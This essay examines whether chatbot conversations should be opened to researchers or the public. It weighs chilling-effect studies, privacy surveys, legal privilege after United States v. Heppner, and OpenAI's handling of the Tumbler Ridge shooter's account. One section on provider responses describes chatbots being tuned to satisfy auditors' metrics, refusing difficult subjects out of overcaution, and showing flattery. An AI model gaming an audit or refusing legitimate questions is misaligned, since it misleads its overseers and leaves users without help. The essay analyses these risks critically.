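Officials have to keep working even if the public may read their chats, but Maria could close the chat. If she expected a stranger to read her question about the eviction, she might leave out her pregnancy, or not ask at all and so never hear about the tenants' advice centre. This is a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech or questions because someone may be watching. It is probably the most serious objection to opening conversations, because it could harm people whose chats no outsider ever reads. It is also hard to measure, because questions people decide not to ask don't appear in any log.

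### What people stopped looking up in 2013

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency obtained data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. The surveillance had gone on for years without most people knowing, so researchers could compare what people looked up before and after they found out.

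In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, taken from a government list of terms related to terrorism. Penney fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the Snowden leaks, then measured the gap between them and the change in slope. Views dropped immediately by more than 30 per cent. Excluding the article on Hamas, whose views had soared during two conflicts in Gaza, the immediate drop was just under 25 per cent, and a monthly rise of about 41,000 views became a monthly fall of about 26,000.

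Traffic to the whole English Wikipedia fell by about 15 per cent at the same time, which leaves about 10 percentage points of the drop specific to the terrorism articles. Traffic to articles about security agencies, which Penney used for comparison, fell by 19 per cent in one analysis and 7 per cent in another, but neither fall was large enough to rule out chance. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised Penney's care but pointed out that the article counts covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That move could explain some of the long decline, but is a poor explanation for a sudden drop in one month.

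Google searches changed in a similar way. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, covers 282 search terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners during 2013. Nearly 6,000 people each rated one term, partly on how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the government. Searches for the terms rated likely to cause such trouble fell by about 10 per cent after the leaks, although Penney cites 5 per cent from the same researchers. Google supplied only an index of each term's popularity, so nobody can convert either figure into a number of searches.

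Americans mainly cut back on searches for terms that might interest the government. In the other countries, people also searched less for personal subjects such as "eating disorder", as Tucker explained in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. Intelligence agencies are unlikely to care who has an eating disorder, so the fear of being watched seems to have spread to subjects that carried no legal risk.

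Being watched by a company can also change what people search for. In March 2012 Google began combining the data it held on each user across its services. For a month or two afterwards, searches for sensitive terms fell by 3 to 7 per cent relative to ordinary ones, and health searches fell the most.

Surveys also suggest that a minority of people changed their habits. Pew Research Center (2015), funded mostly by a charity, The Pew Charitable Trusts, asked Americans who had heard of the surveillance programmes how they had responded. Seventeen per cent said they had changed how they used search engines at least somewhat. Pew also reported that 11 per cent had avoided search terms that might attract scrutiny.

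### From search engines to chatbots

Some people already hold back with chatbots. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, collected about 2.5 million posts from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit and used software to find the 30,240 that discussed security or privacy. Some users said they limited what they told the chatbot. Others thought the convenience was worth the risk, or had given up on keeping anything private. People who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are not typical users, and they may not describe their own habits accurately.

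WildChat's users agreed twice to publication and still raised sensitive topics in almost 15 per cent of the queries that researchers sampled. Advocates of openness can cite this finding, but WildChat was anonymous, and the collection doesn't include anyone put off by the consent screen.

A provider could measure the effect directly by truthfully telling a random half of its new users that approved researchers may read a masked copy of their chats, and the other half that researchers won't. If 5 per cent of first conversations normally concern health, and the notice reduced that to 4.5 per cent, the provider would need about 28,000 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It could publish the two percentages without releasing any chats. It should also record how many people left when they saw the notice, because the notice would have deterred them most.

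Until someone does this, the 2013 results are only a rough guide. They concern one powerful reader that could imprison people, and nobody could opt out. Full publication would probably deter personal questions more than the leaks did, because it adds readers Maria has more reason to fear, such as her landlord and her employer. Approved researchers have no power over her and wouldn't know her name. If she believed that, their access should have a much smaller effect. Anonymous statistics should have a smaller effect still, because they can be produced without anyone new reading her words.

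She might not believe it, though. Marthews and Tucker stress that they measured a reaction to publicity about surveillance, not to the surveillance itself. A headline such as "ChatGPT counts its suicidal users" could frighten people even if the count was anonymous. By OpenAI's estimate, at least 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning in late 2025. If a tenth of them stopped confiding in the chatbot, that would be at least 120,000 people a week. Whether they would be worse off depends on what the chatbot would have told them and whether they turned to another person instead.

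A chilling effect would also distort some of the evidence that openness is supposed to provide. Researchers could still judge the answers to the questions people asked, but they would undercount people's private troubles and might conclude that well-being was improving when people were only becoming more cautious.

### What users expect

Chatbot users are uneasy about privacy but poorly informed. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). Eighty-two per cent called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than for emails but a smaller one than for phone calls and text messages. Asked how far they agreed that their chats would stay private, participants averaged 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. Nearly half had still asked ChatGPT about health.

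In an experiment within the survey, each participant rated the appropriateness of 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied who received them, where and for what purpose, what the chats were about, whether the user had consented, whether the chats were anonymised, and whether personal details were removed. Sharing without telling the user lowered the rating by about 4 points out of 100. Leaving in personal details lowered it by 2, and not anonymising the chats by just over 1. It made no detectable difference whether the data went to a university, an insurer or a government agency, or whether the purpose was research or advertising.

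Tran and colleagues conclude that users care more about safeguards than about who receives the data, which should encourage anyone designing a careful scheme. But they estimate that even a scenario with consent, anonymisation and no personal details would score about 41, on the disapproving side of neutral. These were imaginary cases, and people may react differently to a real request that explains what the research is for. Even so, a provider can't assume that users will approve of access just because the researchers work at a university.

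In a DuckDuckGo survey, 75 per cent of respondents didn't know that law enforcement could subpoena their chatbot conversations, according to TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree*. DuckDuckGo is a search company that competes with Google on privacy and benefits when people worry about this, so an independent pollster should repeat the question. The two surveys are compatible, because a person can doubt that a chat is private without knowing who could obtain it.

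### Warrants against bulk searches

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued in December 2025 that the US Constitution already protects chatbot conversations as it protects letters and emails. On this view, the government must get a warrant by showing a judge probable cause and describing exactly what it wants to search.

EFF is most worried about searches that begin without a suspect. American police have asked Google to identify everyone who searched for a certain phrase. With what Christakis calls a reverse-prompt warrant, they could seek the identity of everyone who entered a certain prompt into a chatbot. If police were looking for one person who had asked how to get abortion pills, for example, such a warrant would expose everyone who had asked. EFF wants AI companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court, to warn users before handing over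 their data so that they can object, and to publish how many demands they receive.

None of this rules out research on chats, and the last promise is itself a form of openness. But the group's warning that the police and litigants will eventually demand any large store of data also applies to an archive built for researchers. The archive would need its own legal protection, similar to the federal certificates of confidentiality that protect participants' data from subpoenas in American health research.

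### A privilege for conversations with AI

A warrant requirement wouldn't stop opponents in a lawsuit from demanding chats, as the publishers suing OpenAI did. In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to preserve deleted chats, Sam Altman suggested a broader protection, something like an "AI privilege". He wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. A legal privilege lets someone keep a conversation out of evidence even when it is relevant.

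Altman has a point, because people now ask chatbots what they would once have asked a professional, and many can't afford the professional. But OpenAI would also benefit, since a broad privilege could keep evidence about its products out of court. The effects would largely depend on who held the privilege. With legal advice, the client decides whether to give it up, not the lawyer. If chatbot users had the same right, Maria could still donate her chats or use them to sue the provider. If the company held the privilege, it could cite her privacy to withhold evidence of its own mistakes.

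The first American court to consider whether existing privileges cover a defendant's chats with a public chatbot decided that they don't. Bradley Heppner, a company executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to work out possible defences. The FBI later searched his home and seized about 31 documents of these exchanges. His lawyers argued that he had prepared the documents for discussions with them, had included information they gave him, and had later shared the results with them.

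In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim of privilege for three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice, as the privilege requires. Because his lawyers hadn't told him to use it, the test was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude says it can't give any. Showing his lawyers the results later made no difference. Rakoff found the third point closer than the others, and said that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. A separate rule protecting material that lawyers prepare for a case didn't apply either, because Heppner had acted on his own. Rakoff added that any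 privileged information Heppner typed into Claude had lost its protection.

The agents already had a search warrant, and Heppner's lawyers did not challenge its validity, so EFF's main safeguard would not have helped him. A provider could weaken the judge's second reason, but not the first, by promising real confidentiality.

In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue that the ruling is flawed and threatens the access to legal help that AI can provide. Someone who can't pay a lawyer has no lawyer to instruct them to use a chatbot. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts Heppner with a Michigan ruling on a person without a lawyer who used ChatGPT in a civil case. Christakis regards the law on preparing a case this way as unsettled, but finds no privilege over the provider's own records, which people can demand in an ordinary divorce or employment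 dispute. If Maria's landlord sued her, he could try to get the chat in which she worked out how to resist him.

If a provider changed its privacy policy to let researchers read chats, a court applying Rakoff's second reason could treat the change as further evidence that users had no right to expect confidentiality. A law that opens logs to researchers should therefore state that this access doesn't weaken a user's claim to keep a chat out of court.

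Rakoff quotes an objection from the legal scholar Ira Robbins that is harder to answer, which is that recognised privileges depend on a trusting human relationship. A lawyer is a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline, whereas a chatbot has no licence. Professional confidentiality also has limits. Since a 1976 ruling, therapists in California have had a duty to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. A provider that wanted a therapist's privilege would have to explain whether it accepted that duty too.

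### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. She killed most of the victims at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. It had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

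In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that software had detected the account and people had then reviewed it. They considered telling the police but saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold. Van Rootselaar later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The company had since made its criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that it would now refer the first account to the police. Altman later apologised to the town. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

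No outsider had access to these chats, but they were not private, since OpenAI's software and staff had read enough of them to ban the user. The company alone decided what to do next. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that the reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested this claim. OpenAI also refused to give the province the chats, so the public doesn't know what ChatGPT said to her.

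British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June 2026 and in September ordered OpenAI to produce documents. The office wants to know, among other things, whether the chatbot's responses could influence behaviour. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

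The commissioner is examining a product, which is a different job from stopping a crime. Someone trying to prevent a shooting needs the user's name and has to act within hours based on what the user wrote, whereas an auditor can take months, doesn't need names, and looks mainly at the chatbot's replies. Opening a random sample of logs to researchers would almost certainly not have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge.

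Reading conversations to prevent crime also leads to more dangerous mistakes. Suppose 100 people among a billion users are planning an attack, and software catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people, roughly a thousand for every real attacker. Reviewers can dismiss most of these flags, but a lower threshold will send the police to more innocent people's homes. Christakis cites an armed police call-out in Strasbourg as one example of what is at stake. In Florida, a woman who had reportedly used Claude like a diary faced charges after Anthropic's system flagged her chats and the company contacted the police, according to TechRadar.

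Auditors could examine how companies make these decisions without making the decisions themselves. Christakis notes that the public can see almost nothing of the criteria, the number of referrals or the error rates. An auditor could read a sample of flagged chats, with names removed, and check how often the company reported harmless people or dismissed serious threats. Users would have good reason to fear auditors who also worked as informants, so the two jobs should stay separate. An auditor who found an immediate threat could send the conversation's code to the provider's emergency team, which could look up the user.

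### How providers might respond

Being watched could improve a provider's behaviour. After users exposed ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's antisemitism, OpenAI and xAI acted within days. A provider that expected outsiders to find a fault would also have more reason to look for it first.

Being read could also teach the chatbot to please its observers. If auditors counted how often a chatbot recommended a crisis line, the easiest way to improve the figure would be to recommend one more often, whether or not it helped. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. A provider might also make its chatbot refuse difficult subjects, as Google did with elections. A refusal looks safe in a published log, but it would leave Maria not knowing whether her notice was lawful.

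Auditors can make this harder by choosing their questions after the conversations and by judging whole replies instead of counting phrases. The provider would then have to improve its answers generally, because it wouldn't know which ones would matter. The chatbot could still become too cautious overall, so auditors should also count unnecessary refusals as errors.

The easiest way for a provider to avoid scrutiny is to keep fewer logs. Under the EU's rules, a company can object to a researcher's request for data if it doesn't have access to the data. Deleting chats early also protects users from hackers, litigants and the police, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a provider did it to protect users, to avoid scrutiny or both.

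A law could require providers to keep a small random sample of conversations and let them delete the rest. If 1.2 billion people each had one conversation a week and the provider kept one in 10,000, it would store 120,000 a week, or about 3.1 million over six months. With that sample, it could estimate the rate of a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 to within about 11 per cent. Each of Maria's chats would have a one in 10,000 chance of being kept. The provider would have to tell her about that chance even when she pressed "delete", which some users would find unacceptable.

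### Which designs answer which objections

Advocates of openness can reply that the present system also discourages people from speaking freely, or would if they understood it. Contractors and safety staff already read chats, and telling users this doesn't wrong them, even if it makes them more careful. Outside oversight of the provider might also make people more willing to confide. But these points are a reason to be honest about who reads chats now, and they don't show that adding more readers is harmless.

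| Objection | Design that best answers it | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| People will stop asking sensitive questions | Anonymous statistics, or donation after the conversation | Some users won't believe the promise, and donors aren't typical |
| Police and litigants will seize the research archive | Legal protection for the archive, and early deletion | The provider's own logs are still exposed |
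| Auditors will become informants | Masked samples, with a separate emergency team at the provider | Someone has to define an emergency |
| Providers will tune replies for observers | Random samples, with topics chosen afterwards | The chatbot may become too cautious about everything |
| Providers will delete the evidence | A small compulsory sample | A few chats survive against the user's wishes |

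Full publication is missing from the middle column because it addresses none of the first three objections. It lets anyone study replies on any topic, which makes it harder to tune a chatbot to suit a particular auditor, but people would then also write for an audience.

Companies may settle part of the argument through technology before lawmakers do. On 13 May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that runs its AI inside hardware Meta can't see into. A provider that can't read a chat can't easily hand it to the police or a litigant, or lose it in a breach, as Christakis notes, but it also can't step in to prevent harm. Auditors couldn't get a sample from the provider either. Users could still donate their side of the record if the app let them save it, and researchers could still test the chatbot with invented tenants. But if the chatbot gave Maria the wrong notice period, nobody else would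 find out unless she told them.
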